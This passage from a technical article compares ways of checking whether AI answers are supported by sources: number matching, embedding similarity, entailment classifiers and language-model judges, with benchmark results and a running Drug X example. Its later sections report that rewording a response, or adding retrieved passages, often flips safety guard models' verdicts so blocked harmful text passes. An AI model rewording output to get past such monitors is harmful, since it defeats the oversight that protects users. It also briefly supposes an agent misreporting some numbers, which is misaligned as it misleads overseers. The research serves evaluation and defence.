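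Because it is this strict, the checker certifies only about 23 percent of the numbers in a typical submission. It also skips whole numbers, since most are counts or years, so it would never check the 12 in answer B.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the evidence the annotators had seen. It accepted 95 percent of the traceable numbers, far more than the checker, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 untraceable ones, while the checker accepted 7. All 19 were real numbers from the wrong place. Of the 129 numbers not used for tuning, the checker and the model both accepted 52, of which 51 were traceable.

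Certification covers only provenance, so the checker can also certify the result of a flawed experiment.

### When a match fails

A number the checker does not certify may still be right. In the labelled sample, 80 of the 126 uncertified numbers were traceable, so treating "not certified" as "false" would usually have been wrong. Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 of these cases. In 13, the checker had found the right entry, but its score fell just short of the threshold, typically because the sentence reported several numbers. In 18, a different entry scored higher, and in the other six the decoys matched equally well.

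The checker certified 76 and 63 percent of the numbers from two OpenAI agents, but only 8 to 17 percent from seven others. The benchmark's judge had given one of those seven, Claude Opus 5.5, high integrity scores. The agent may have reported its main results correctly and the rest carelessly, but a low certification rate alone does not show that an agent's numbers were false.

Rules that match words produce even more false alarms. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (Hallak, Ziser and Chechik, 2026) audited two such rules on 140 answers to people asking which car to buy. Each answer included a list of facts about the user. One rule flagged the list as incomplete if it lacked any recognized term from the request. The other flagged a listed fact as invented if it shared less than half of its main words with the request or contained a number not in the request. A single assistant, not an independent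 human annotator, supplied the labels, so the figures are rough.

| Rule | Agreement with labels | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing facts | 96 of 138 (69.6%) | 25 of 88 | 17 of 50 |
| Invented facts | 44 of 123 (35.8%) | 2 of 26 | 77 of 97 |

These figures leave out cases where the assistant was unsure. The rule for invented facts agreed with the labels only about a third of the time. Nearly all its mistakes were false alarms, and it missed just two errors. Some of the flagged items were paraphrases or the same number in another format. The rules also fail when the program can't find the list of facts in an answer. Neither one raises a flag, so the unchecked answer looks clean.

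Checks written by language models show the same imbalance. *VerifierBench* (2026) had 19 models write programs to check the work of AI agents. Depending on the model, these programs accepted 4 to 21 percent of the invalid solutions but failed to accept 30 to 79 percent of the valid ones.

How a verifier treats a failed match can matter more than how it matches. In *HALLMARK*'s citation tests, a cautious rule-based checker caught 82 percent of the invented references and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the real ones. Verifiers that had a language model search several databases caught 97 to 99 percent of the invented references but wrongly flagged 43 to 48 percent of the real ones. These false alarms came mainly from a rule that flagged a reference if any one database lacked it, because real papers are often missing from a database. In a simplified version of the test with the same databases and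 title matching, changing only how the verifier combined the results changed the false alarm rate about fifteenfold.

A match is therefore good evidence when it would be unlikely to happen by chance, as with an independently computed answer or a precise number under the right label. Finding the number 12 somewhere in a leaflet is weak evidence because it could easily be a coincidence. A failed match mostly shows that the rule could not settle the question, so the verifier should pass the claim to another check or a person. A strict rule would certify neither answer A nor answer D about Drug X, although A is faithful and D is dangerous. A verifier has to compare what the answers mean to tell them apart.

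## Checks that compare embeddings

An embedding check can match a claim to a source sentence that shares none of its words. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The check then measures how similar the two lists are. The models discussed here produce between 384 and about 4,000 numbers for a text of any length, and comparing two lists takes a tiny fraction of a second.

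### From text to verdict

Developers train an embedding model on pairs of related texts. Training adjusts the model until related texts get similar lists and unrelated texts get different ones. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists, a and b:

cosine = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. With only two numbers per text, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) each have length 5, so:

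cosine = (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96

A simple verifier embeds the answer and each source passage, then measures the cosine similarity between the answer and each passage. Two embeddings that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1. The verifier passes the answer if the highest similarity reaches a threshold, such as 0.80.

The right threshold depends on the embedding model. In *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025) compared three embedding models on short pairs of terms because they needed a way to score free-text answers taken from medical reports. MiniLM and MPNet are general models, and the third had extra training on medical text.

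| Pair | MiniLM | MPNet | Medical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack / Myocardial infarction | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| Arm / Upper extremity | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Bladder / Head-and-neck | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| No evidence of tumour / Evidence of tumour | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| History of diabetes / No history of diabetes | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.97 |

The first two rows show that embeddings can detect similar meanings in different words. "Arm" and "upper extremity" have no words in common, so a word-matching rule misses the similarity, but the medical model scores them at 0.90. Answer A about Drug X, the faithful paraphrase, should also score higher with embeddings than with word matching.

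Answer D, which the word-overlap check flagged, probably also scores higher with embeddings. An embedding model is likely to place its phrase "expectant mothers" close to "pregnant women", which makes D look more like the source sentence it misrepresents.

### Negation

The last two rows of the table show that all three models scored two opposite statements about a tumour higher than two names for a heart attack. Any threshold that accepts the synonyms will therefore also accept the contradiction. Spaanderman and colleagues still chose the medical model because it handled synonyms best, but they recommend separate rule-based fields wherever negation matters.

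Longer sentences can make this worse. Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026), in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, took a 44-word sentence saying that funding for certain grants "may be available". Changing that phrase to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96 with the original, while changing it to "may not be available" gave 0.98.

*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) traces this to training. Related texts tend to share vocabulary, subject and sentence structure, so a model learns to group texts by those features, whether or not they are true. "Sydney" and "Canberra" fit a question about Australia's capital about equally well on those features. Answer C, which only drops a "not", would almost certainly pass.

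*Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (2021) found that sentences altered with negations or antonyms scored, on average, as more similar to their originals than pairs that experts had rated as highly similar, although the test set was small.

Hand-picked pairs exaggerate the weakness. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, ran a larger test on eight general-purpose models. The models scored a close paraphrase of a sentence above a negated copy 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With looser paraphrases, rated by people as only roughly equivalent, the negated copy scored higher in about half the cases. A verifier is therefore least reliable on answers that reword their source freely, as generators often do.

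### Attempts to repair it

An embedding may contain information that cosine similarity doesn't reflect. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined text embeddings in models that match captions to images. Adding "not" to a phrase moved its embedding in a fairly consistent direction, but the similarity score reflected the change poorly.

Cao's repair rests on the same idea. The cosine is a sum with one term for each position in the list, so some positions may separate negations from paraphrases better than others. The method has three steps:

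1. For each training sentence, compute every position's contribution to its similarity with a paraphrase and with a negated copy.
2. Subtract the second from the first and average the result over all training sentences.
3. Give positions with a larger average difference exponentially more weight.

This raised accuracy on simple negation from 77 to 82 percent. On a harder test, the models had to pick the right paraphrase from three sentences that mixed negations with antonyms. Training on 200 examples raised accuracy on this test from 59 to 74 percent, and using 1,000 examples added only about one point more. The best model Cao tested, which was built on a large language model, improved from 82 to 87 percent on the same test.

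Retraining the embedding model changes the similarity scores more. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 write negated and hedged versions of 31,000 sentences for *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*. They trained MPNet to place each sentence near its hedged versions and far from its negated ones. MPNet's similarity score for "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39.

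On NevIR, a benchmark of paired search queries that differ in a negation, the original MPNet scored 8 percent and the retrained version scored 41 percent. A model gets credit only if it ranks the same two documents correctly for both queries. A model that ignores the negation ranks them the same way twice and always gets one query wrong, so it can score below the 25 percent expected from guessing.

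The retraining lowered scores on general retrieval tests from 43 to 36 and on clustering from 44 to 37. A developer could keep the old model for search and use the new one only for checking. The training also treats "I will probably go" as close to "I will go", so a verifier built on this model might more easily pass an answer that states as fact what its source only suggests. Truong and colleagues did not test that use.

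### Numbers

Embeddings also represent numbers poorly. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For example, one answer to "Who owns over 15% of the company?" gave Alice a 20 percent stake, and the other gave her 5 percent. Across 13 embedding models, the right answer scored higher only 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. One model reached 74 percent on decimals such as 0.8, but the models' average on four-digit whole numbers was no better than chance.

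This test requires a model to represent that 20 is more than 15, whereas a check against a source only has to detect that two numbers differ. But the way embeddings represent numbers doesn't help much with that either. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found that in 19 of 24 models, the similarity between two numbers followed their spelling more closely than their size.

Answer B matches the source except that it has a 12 where the source has a 2, so an embedding check would very likely pass it. A number lookup also passes it, so running both checks would not help.

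### The Semantic Illusion

Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, made the broadest case against embedding checks. The paper combines three scores, each of which is higher for a more suspect answer:

- **Distance from the source:** 1 minus the highest cosine between the whole answer and any retrieved document.
- **Weakest sentence:** an entailment classifier, a model trained to say whether one text supports another, rates each sentence against the documents. The score is 1 minus the rating of the least supported sentence.
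- **Unmatched words:** the share of the answer's content words whose similarity to every word in the source is below 0.3.

The combined score is their average. Only the first and third compare similarity directly, so the experiment tests more than embeddings.

Sinha then used conformal calibration, which uses known errors to set a threshold that keeps the miss rate below a chosen level. Suppose the target is 5 percent and the calibration set has 599 wrong answers. The method scores them, sorts the scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the 30th. It flags every new answer that scores at or above the threshold. A new wrong answer of the same kind is equally likely to land in any of the 600 gaps before, between and after the sorted scores. Thirty of those gaps lie below the threshold, so the chance of a miss is 30 in 600, or 5 percent.

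The result holds whatever the score measures, as long as new errors resemble the ones used for calibration. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) examines a related method that uses such a threshold to remove parts of an answer instead of flagging the whole answer.

Sinha applied the method to four sets of answers, with a target of 5 percent misses.

| Test set | Origin of the wrong answers | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
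|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 4.2% | 0% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT wrote them for the benchmark | 5.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Six models made them in ordinary tasks | 5.5% | 87.7% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3 made them in biographies | 3.5% | 50% |

The miss rate was close to its target every time, but the verifier was usable only on swapped answers. A swapped answer responds to a different question, so it is far from the source in subject, which is what an embedding measures. Sinha uses the term "semantic illusion" for the other errors, which stay close to the source in subject and style.

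A guaranteed miss rate is of little use when the verifier flags nearly everything. If a generator gets 200 of 1,000 answers wrong, a verifier with the HaluEval rates flags 189 of the wrong answers and all 800 correct ones. It passes 11 answers, all of them wrong. The miss rate is 5.5 percent, almost exactly as guaranteed, but the error rate among the answers that pass is 100 percent, compared with 20 percent without a verifier.

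The RAGTruth rates are less absurd. The verifier would pass 11 wrong answers and about 98 correct ones, so about 10 percent of the answers it passed would be wrong. But it would flag the other 891, and somebody would have to review nearly nine in ten answers. Sinha acknowledges that such a guarantee is "operationally meaningless". Relaxing the target to let 20 percent of HaluEval's errors through did not help much, as the false alarm rate was still 90 percent.

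### Weak points in the argument

Sinha compares these results with those of a language-model judge, GPT-4o-mini, which was asked whether each HaluEval answer was faithful. It raised false alarms on only 7 percent of the correct answers. Sinha calls the judge the gold standard, but it missed 33 percent of the errors. Sinha estimates that at the same miss rate, the embedding-based score would raise false alarms on about 78 percent of correct answers. The judge is clearly better on this test, but it is still a weak safety layer because it misses a third of the errors.

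HaluEval itself is a more serious problem. ChatGPT produced its errors because the benchmark's developers asked for false answers, though the paper describes them as real hallucinations. People wrote the correct answers, so the two groups also differ in style. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) reports that choosing the shortest candidate picks out the correct HaluEval answer 95.9 percent of the time. A classifier that looks only at which words an answer contains, without the source, reaches an AUROC of 0.966. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) also found that wrong answers tend to be longer, in HaluEval and elsewhere, and that length alone often worked as well as more elaborate detectors.

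In Sinha's figures, the embedding-based score did worse than chance. A rule that flagged 67 percent of answers at random would catch 67 percent of the errors and raise false alarms on 67 percent of correct answers, but the score raised them on 78 percent. If correct and wrong answers received similar scores, as Sinha argues, the result should have matched chance. A likely cause is that a very short correct answer resembles a long passage less than a false answer written as a full sentence does. Sinha did not test this, but the 100 percent figure is probably due in large part to how HaluEval was made.

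About 92 percent of the 238 WikiBio biographies contain errors, which leaves roughly 19 correct ones, far too few for a reliable false alarm rate. In Sinha's paper, wrong answers scored higher on average than correct ones on both WikiBio (0.162 against 0.066) and HaluEval (0.332 against 0.302). These averages contradict Sinha's claim that the scores run in opposite directions on the two sets, a claim the paper uses to distinguish crude inventions by GPT-3 from subtle errors by ChatGPT.

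Sinha predicts from this distinction that embedding checks will get worse as generators improve. The prediction is plausible, but comparing WikiBio with HaluEval doesn't establish it, because they differ in the task and in how the errors arose, as well as in the generator.

RAGTruth provides the best evidence in the paper, because models made its errors while trying to do the task. The test included only 65 correct answers, of which the verifier flagged 57, so the actual false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 77 to 95 percent. The models that generated the answers are also old by now. Still, even a false alarm rate of 77 percent would make a poor verifier, and flagging answers at random would have given a rate of 94.5 percent at the same miss rate.

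### Results from 2026

Marín got a seemingly opposite result on HaluEval. The cosine between question and answer, without the source, reached an AUROC of 0.941. A score that compares the answer's distance from the question with its distance from the source averaged 0.805 across five embedding models. However, Sinha and Marín compared different pairs of texts, and the benchmark's strong quirks of length and style can raise or lower a score. Neither result is good evidence of how well these checks catch errors that generators make by accident.

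Marín likewise thinks that a detector that does very well on HaluEval has most likely picked up traces of the instruction to write something false. To avoid those traces, Marín asked a person to answer 212 questions from memory on subjects the person did not know well, including medicine, finance and programming. Each invented answer was within 20 percent of the correct answer's length. Marín then used four embedding models to count how often the correct answer was closer to the question than the invented one.

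| Origin of the wrong answers | Correct answer closer to the question |
|---|---|
| HaluEval | 88–97% |
| A person answering from memory | 69–78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked for plausible falsehoods | 73–76% |

Random guessing would score 50 percent, so the embeddings carried some information even about the more natural errors. But the test is easier than verification because it pairs every wrong answer with a correct one. A verifier receives a single answer and has to compare its score with a fixed threshold.

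Detection also varied widely by subject. In subjects where the wrong answer borrowed words from a neighbouring topic, the correct answer was closer 87.8 percent of the time. For example, a wrong answer about how the gene-editing tool CRISPR works described repairing the folding of proteins. In subjects where answers follow a fixed template, such as explanations of programming commands, the figure was 56.9 percent. A wrong answer there keeps the usual structure and vocabulary and changes only the details.

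On TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, the cosine similarity between question and answer had an AUROC of 0.365. The false answers were usually closer to the question than the true ones, so the check would have favoured the misconceptions. These experiments used no source text, and one person wrote all 212 invented answers. The results are better evidence of which errors embeddings can separate from correct answers than of how often any particular product misses errors.

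Kersting and colleagues tested a check that uses cosine similarity to compare sentences with a source, the US Code of Federal Regulations. A language model had rewritten sentences either faithfully or with a changed meaning, and the check could leave the least certain half of cases undecided. Among the cases it decided, it missed 1,185 of 4,751 altered sentences, or 25 percent, and flagged only 6 of 10,606 faithful ones. The false alarm rate was so low partly because the instructions for the faithful versions asked for only slight changes in wording. Kersting and colleagues link the misses to cosine similarity's weakness with negation.

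The check was also tested on answers that a smaller model had given without access to the regulations. It reached an F1 of about 86 percent with half the cases left undecided. Flagging all 829 answers would give a higher F1, about 93 percent, because 714 of them were wrong.

The best threshold for these legal answers was a cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) of 0.20. When Kersting and colleagues used the same kind of check to distinguish new books from ones already in a collection, the best threshold for sentence pairs was 0.42. A threshold chosen on one collection of texts can therefore be badly wrong for another, even with the same embedding model.

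### Where embeddings do help

Embeddings work better for checking whether texts broadly agree. *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)* (2026) has a generator answer the same question several times and uses embeddings to measure how much the answers differ. Wide disagreement suggests that the generator is uncertain. The method detected errors about as well as methods that compare every pair of answers with an entailment classifier, with less computation. It can't catch an error that the generator repeats every time, since those answers agree.

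Sinha suggests using embeddings, which take little compute, as a first filter and sending only the flagged answers to a language model. At the RAGTruth rates, the filter would flag about 89 percent of the answers, so it would save very little compute. Loosening the threshold would save more, but the language model would never check any wrong answer that the filter passed. A safer use of embeddings is to find the source passages most relevant to a claim, then use another check to judge the claim. For answer C, the embeddings would very likely retrieve the sentence "Drug X has not been tested in pregnant women", and the next check would then have to detect the "not".

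## Entailment classifiers and language-model judges

An entailment classifier takes the claim and the source as a single input, whereas an embedding model processes each text separately. The classifier can therefore compare "has been tested" in answer C with "has not been tested" in the source. A language-model judge also receives both texts, along with written instructions. Classifiers and judges are the usual replacements for rules and embeddings. They are more accurate on free text but need far more computation. On the main public test, the best ones in November 2026 still missed between a fifth and a third of unsupported claims.

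### From two texts to a score

Developers train an entailment classifier on pairs of texts with known labels. For a new pair, it produces three raw scores: s for "the source supports the claim", c for "the source contradicts it" and o for "the source leaves it open". A standard formula turns these into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(supports) = eˢ / (eˢ + eᶜ + eᵒ)

Suppose the raw scores for answer C are 0, 4 and 1. Then P(supports) is 1 / (1 + 54.6 + 2.7), or about 0.02, and P(contradicts) is 0.94, so the verifier flags the claim.

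Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025), in *HalluGuard*, illustrate the three labels with a report that Apple's shares hit a record after strong international sales. The report supports the claim that the shares hit a record, contradicts the claim that they fell sharply, and leaves open whether demand for the iPhone X in emerging markets drove the rise. HalluGuard, a small model that checks claims, flags contradicted and open claims alike.

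This choice matters for answer D, "Expectant mothers can take Drug X without worry". According to the source, nobody has tested the drug in pregnant women. The source doesn't state that the drug harms them, so a classifier could reasonably label D as open. A verifier that flags only contradictions would then pass D.

Early classifiers worked best on short texts, so developers had to combine many small verdicts. Tamber and colleagues describe two well-known systems of this kind: SummaC, which scored pairs of sentences, and AlignScore, which used larger chunks. A common way to combine the scores has two steps:

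1. Score each claim against every passage of the source and keep the highest support score.
2. Turn the claims' scores into one score for the answer, by taking either the average or the lowest.

If nine of an answer's ten claims score 0.95 and one scores 0.05, the answer passes a threshold of 0.50 when the scores are averaged (0.86) but fails when the lowest score is used. Using the lowest score catches more errors but also causes more false alarms. A classifier that wrongly rejects 5 percent of supported claims, with independent errors, will flag 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent, of correct answers with ten claims.

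Keeping only the best passage causes a different problem, because a faithful claim may depend on more than one. For example, "Nobody has tested Drug X in pregnancy, when migraine is common" is faithful, but it combines two sentences of the source, and neither supports it alone. Godbole and Jia found that the five verifiers they tested had a similar bias against outputs that drew on distant parts of the source.

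### Asking a language model

A prompted judge needs no special training. The developer writes a prompt that includes the source and the claim and asks whether the source supports the claim. The judge can process a long source in one piece, and the developer can change the standard just by editing the prompt. The judge can also generate an explanation of its verdict, which helps a reviewer find the relevant passage.

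However, the wording of the prompt affects the result. Tamber and colleagues had Qwen-2.5-72B judge whole summaries using two different prompts. Its balanced accuracy, averaged over four datasets, was 67.4 percent with one prompt and 75.3 percent with the other.

A judge doesn't have to write an explanation. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, do Rosario and Atef (2026) limited their judge's output to a single token, the unit of text that a language model produces at each step. In 2026, several companies released "decision models", which answer a closed question with a probability and generate no text. Examples are TypeSafe's Jev, Cloudflare's Clef and Bespoke Labs' Nimble. A public catalogue already offers dozens of them, according to *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026). Decision models are classifiers that take their question from a prompt, so the distinction between entailment classifiers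 and language-model judges is now less clear.

### What the checks cost

For a reply with 12 claims and a source with 50 sentences, an embedding check runs its model 62 times, once for each claim and sentence, and can store the 50 results for the source. A classifier that compares every claim with every sentence runs 600 times. A judge that receives the full source with each claim runs 12 times, but it is usually a much larger model and has to process the whole source each time, unless the system can reuse that work.

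Using several judges costs more. GauntletScore, the system that Hobbs and Hinson built and sell, checks every claim with two fast decision models. A slower, more expensive general model also checks the claim unless both fast models find it supported with high confidence. On the benchmark, the fast models settled only 20 percent of claims without the general model, and they were right on 98.7 percent of those. At that rate, the reply with 12 claims would need at least 33 or 34 model calls.

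Other cascades save more. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), Jev's verdict stands if its confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise a stronger judge decides without seeing that verdict. *To Jev or Not to Jev* reports that one such cascade let Jev decide 53.7 percent of items and lost 0.6 points of accuracy. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that, on most of its test sets, cascades could match the best single judge at less than half the cost, although the task was grading answers against a rubric, not checking them against a source. Hobbs and Hinson also cite a panel of ten small open models that came within about 2.9 points of a leading judge at roughly 1/64 of the price.

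Letting a judge reason at length takes more time and can keep it from reaching a verdict. When She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, set the open model GPT-oss-20B to high reasoning effort, it reached its token limit before giving a verdict in about 20 percent of cases.

### Accuracy on shared tests

The public test LLM-AggreFact contains 29,320 claims from 11 datasets. A model's overall score is the unweighted average of its balanced accuracies on those datasets. The table combines results that Hobbs and Hinson collected in November 2026 with results that Bergeron and colleagues published in late 2025. Model sizes are in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

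| System | Results from | Size | Average | REVEAL | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 2026 | three models | 79.5% | 90.6% | 60.0% |
| nimble-v4-max | 2026 | 27 | 79.5% | 89.0% | 60.4% |
| Clef | 2026 | 27 | 79.0% | 89.6% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2025 | 32 | 77.6% | 90.0% | 60.2% |
| MiniCheck-7B | 2025 | 7 | 77.4% | 88.0% | 59.2% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 2025 | 8 | 76.5% | 89.6% | 59.6% |
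| HalluGuard | 2025 | 4 | 75.7% | 89.3% | 60.0% |

A year of work added about two points, which is also the width of GauntletScore's 95 percent confidence interval, so the order of the top systems means little. The labels have also been public for years, so any of these models may have seen them in training.

Stronger general models don't seem to help much on this task. On 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact, Do Rosario and Atef found no statistical difference in accuracy between a decision model and a leading language model, though the two made different errors. By contrast, on JudgeBench, where a judge has to pick the correct one of two answers, GPT-6 scored 93.1 percent and Jev 78.6 percent, and GPT-6 correctly judged 60 of the 75 pairs Jev got wrong. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to experts' questions, no system in either comparison got above 61 percent on the full test, including GPT-4o from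 2024. Such different models all stop at the same level, so part of the problem is probably the labels or the definition of "supported".

The average also hides large differences between kinds of text. These are GauntletScore's error rates on five of the datasets:

| Dataset | Type of claim | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVEAL | Steps in a chain of reasoning | 14.7% | 4.0% |
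| AggreFact-CNN | News summaries of several sentences | 42.1% | 5.0% |
| AggreFact-XSum | One-sentence news summaries | 15.0% | 35.1% |
| WiCE | Wikipedia statements and their cited sources | 7.3% | 28.8% |
| ExpertQA | Answers to experts' questions | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Average of all 11 | | 22.8% | 18.1% |

The CNN summaries are mostly right, with one wrong detail. GauntletScore has the highest leaderboard score on them but missed 24 of the 57 bad ones. When its two fast models judged each summary as a whole, they missed 36 and 38. Much of the improvement came from checking the summaries sentence by sentence.

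On XSum and WiCE, the system was too strict. It kept only 71 percent of the supported WiCE claims, while one of its fast models alone kept 88 percent. In a small sample of errors, reviewed by AI agents but not checked by a person, the mistaken rejections mostly involved fair paraphrases or trivial missing details. An added rule that compares numbers in the claim and the source didn't obviously help, since it caught 29 unsupported claims but rejected 107 supported ones.

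Tamber and colleagues' 2025 comparison covers older models but tests more ways of using them. Several of the researchers worked for Vectara, which makes one of the classifiers tested. The team ran seven trained classifiers and six prompted models on four sets of summaries. GPT-4o had the best average, 77.4 percent, when judging whole summaries. Vectara's classifier, with 110 million parameters, reached 67.1 percent at best, which beat some prompted models many times its size.

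Splitting summaries into claims raised the average for only four of the seven classifiers. The four largest prompted models all did better on whole summaries, but the prompts also differed, which may explain some of the difference. Splitting seems to help most when the checker is weak.

FaithBench, which contains the disputed summaries described earlier, was the hardest of the four sets. No method exceeded 68.8 percent on it without further help. The prompt for the judge that reached 84.0 percent included nine other summaries of the same article, with people's notes on every error. A verifier in ordinary use has no such notes for a new document.

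### Two demands on a verifier

Any verifier should give the same verdict to two claims with the same meaning, which GauntletScore has trouble doing when a claim is paraphrased. It is just as important that the verdict change when a small edit alters the meaning so that the source no longer supports the claim.

To meet the first demand for Drug X, a verifier must pass answer A however a generator words it. To meet the second, it must pass "Drug X has not been tested in pregnant women" and flag answer C. Either demand is easy to meet alone. For example, a verifier that passes everything never changes its verdict on a paraphrase, so it would get a perfect score on a test that uses only paraphrases.

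Classifiers and judges have trouble meeting the first demand. Godbole and Jia found that the verifiers they tested were biased against heavily paraphrased outputs, which would cause more false alarms on answers like A.

### Guard models and paraphrases

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, measured how often rewording changes the verdicts of six guard models, which are classifiers that screen a chatbot's responses for harmful content. Guard models don't check whether a source supports a response, so the rates below are not miss rates for grounding checks. But grounding checks could well have the same weakness, since the models behind them are built in a similar way.

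Each guard gave a response a safety score from 0 to 1 and classified it as safe at 0.5 or above. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, then paraphrased the responses. A response counted as flipped if at least one of its paraphrases scored on the other side of 0.5. The table gives the share of responses that flipped before and after the training that Pinneri and Louizos propose.

| Guard model | First score up to 0.25 (unsafe) | Between 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.75 or more (safe) |
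|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0% → 22.2% | 83.3% → 60.8% | 0.25% → 0.56% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.0% → 7.3% | 76.9% → 46.3% | 0.80% → 0.96% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60.0% → 0% | 23.6% → 15.8% | 0.06% → 0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 35.7% → 9.0% | 48.6% → 36.2% | 0.77% → 0.44% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9% → 5.3% | 50.0% → 42.5% | 0.58% → 0.28% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1% → 3.0% | 51.4% → 16.2% | 0.49% → 0.50% |

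The first column may be only weak evidence that rewording a confidently blocked response will often get it through, because the unsafe band seems to have been tiny. Pinneri and Louizos don't say how many responses were in each band, but 60.0 percent could be 3 of 5 and 35.7 percent could be 5 of 14, whereas the 0.06 percent in the safe band requires at least 1,500 responses. Some of the responses that a guard scored as unsafe may also have been harmless, in which case the flip corrected a false alarm.

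Some paraphrases changed the meaning, and the model that wrote them also selected which to keep. On a separate set of sentence pairs rated by people, 36 percent of the pairs the model accepted at its basic setting were not close enough in meaning. A stricter setting cut this to 8 percent, but the model then accepted only 6.5 percent of the true paraphrases.

In one published example, Llama Guard gave a score of 0.26 to a response saying that people with mental disabilities should be shut away from society, and 0.87 to a politer version that recommended separating them "for their own protection". The politer version is just as harmful, but it also adds a reason, so the two don't mean exactly the same thing and tone may not explain the whole difference in scores.

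The proposed training needs no human labels. It picks one target score for each set of paraphrases and trains the guard to bring every score in the set closer to it:

loss = average of |score of each paraphrase − target|

Using the mean of the scores as the target reduced flips the most, but partly by pushing scores up toward safe. Some guards no longer rated anything as confidently unsafe, and average accuracy on a separate safety test fell. Pinneri and Louizos therefore chose a target that depends on the spread of the scores. For example, if a few paraphrases score much higher than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile, so those few don't pull it up. With this target, accuracy rose by an average of 1.6 points.

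They report that training cut flips by about 58 percent. That figure weights the three bands equally, so a handful of unsafe responses counts as much as more than a thousand safe ones. When they split the responses only at 0.5, the average flip rate across the six guards fell from 68 to 45 percent for responses first called unsafe, but rose from 1.6 to 2.6 percent for those first called safe. The latter rate rose in five of the six models. Training reduced the problem, but a reworded version of a blocked response still often got through.

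### Claims rewritten by a language model

*How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, October 2026) tests a task closer to grounding. Eleven open models judged whether a table or figure from a scientific paper supported a claim. Each of the 788 claims came with two versions of the evidence, one that supported it and one altered to refute it. A model got credit for a pair only if it judged both versions correctly, so the test also covers the second demand, but it edits the evidence instead of the claim. The best model got 62 percent of the pairs right and the worst 4 percent.

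Another language model then rewrote the claims, for instance to correct the grammar, impress reviewers or sound more cautious. In a separate condition, it inserted a single word such as "approximately" or "noteworthy". Accuracy mostly stayed about the same, partly because individual verdicts changed in both directions and the changes cancelled out. Even after a grammar correction, 3 to 12 percent of verdicts flipped, depending on the model and on whether the evidence supported the claim. Some of these flips are probably due to chance, since each verdict came from ten randomly sampled runs, which can give a different result on an unchanged claim.

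Cautious wording had a more consistent effect. It made all 11 models accept refuted claims more often, raising the share of runs with the answer "supported" by 2 to 9 percentage points. In most cases this was too little to change the verdict, because the models usually gave the same answer in nearly all ten runs. Verdicts on claims with less clear evidence would be easier to change.

The models may have been right to react. "Roughly 30 percent" is easier to support than "30 percent", so a good verifier should accept it more readily. Wu and colleagues checked for such changes of meaning with a filter that looked for hedging words just before numbers, units or comparisons. It flagged 26 percent of the cautious rewrites. They retested one model without the flagged rewrites, and the shift was almost as large.

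Four researchers from the team also compared 282 rewrites with their originals and found the meaning preserved in 81.8 percent of their judgments. The figure was 78.1 percent for the cautious rewrites that had passed the filter, so the filter missed many changes. The researchers applied different standards, with one seeing a change of meaning in about 5 percent of cases and another in 33 percent. They also followed lenient guidelines, which treated "consistently outperforms" and "arguably outperforms" as the same factual claim. Part of the effect of cautious wording is therefore probably a correct response to a weaker claim.

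### Adding documents to the prompt

A verdict can also change when only the surrounding text changes. She et al. tested this on five guard models, which again judge whether a response is harmful, not whether it is supported. They collected 54,179 responses to harmful requests and had each guard judge every response twice, once with only the request and once with five related Wikipedia passages added. The passages were harmless and had no bearing on whether the response was harmful, so the verdict should have stayed the same. It flipped 5 to 15 percent of the time, depending on the guard, averaging 8.4 percent.

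The team checked 150 of these flips by hand and found that the first verdict had been correct in 64 percent of them. Most of the flips required only one passage. For four of the five guards, randomly chosen passages caused slightly fewer flips than relevant ones, perhaps because text on another subject is easier to ignore.

Telling the guards to disregard the documents slightly reduced flips in all five. More reasoning lowered the flip rate for the larger GPT-oss model by about 1.5 points. A grounding verifier can't disregard the documents, because its verdict depends on them. Giving it fewer passages might reduce the distraction, but for answer C it could also remove the one sentence that contains the "not".

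## Claims that are implied but never stated

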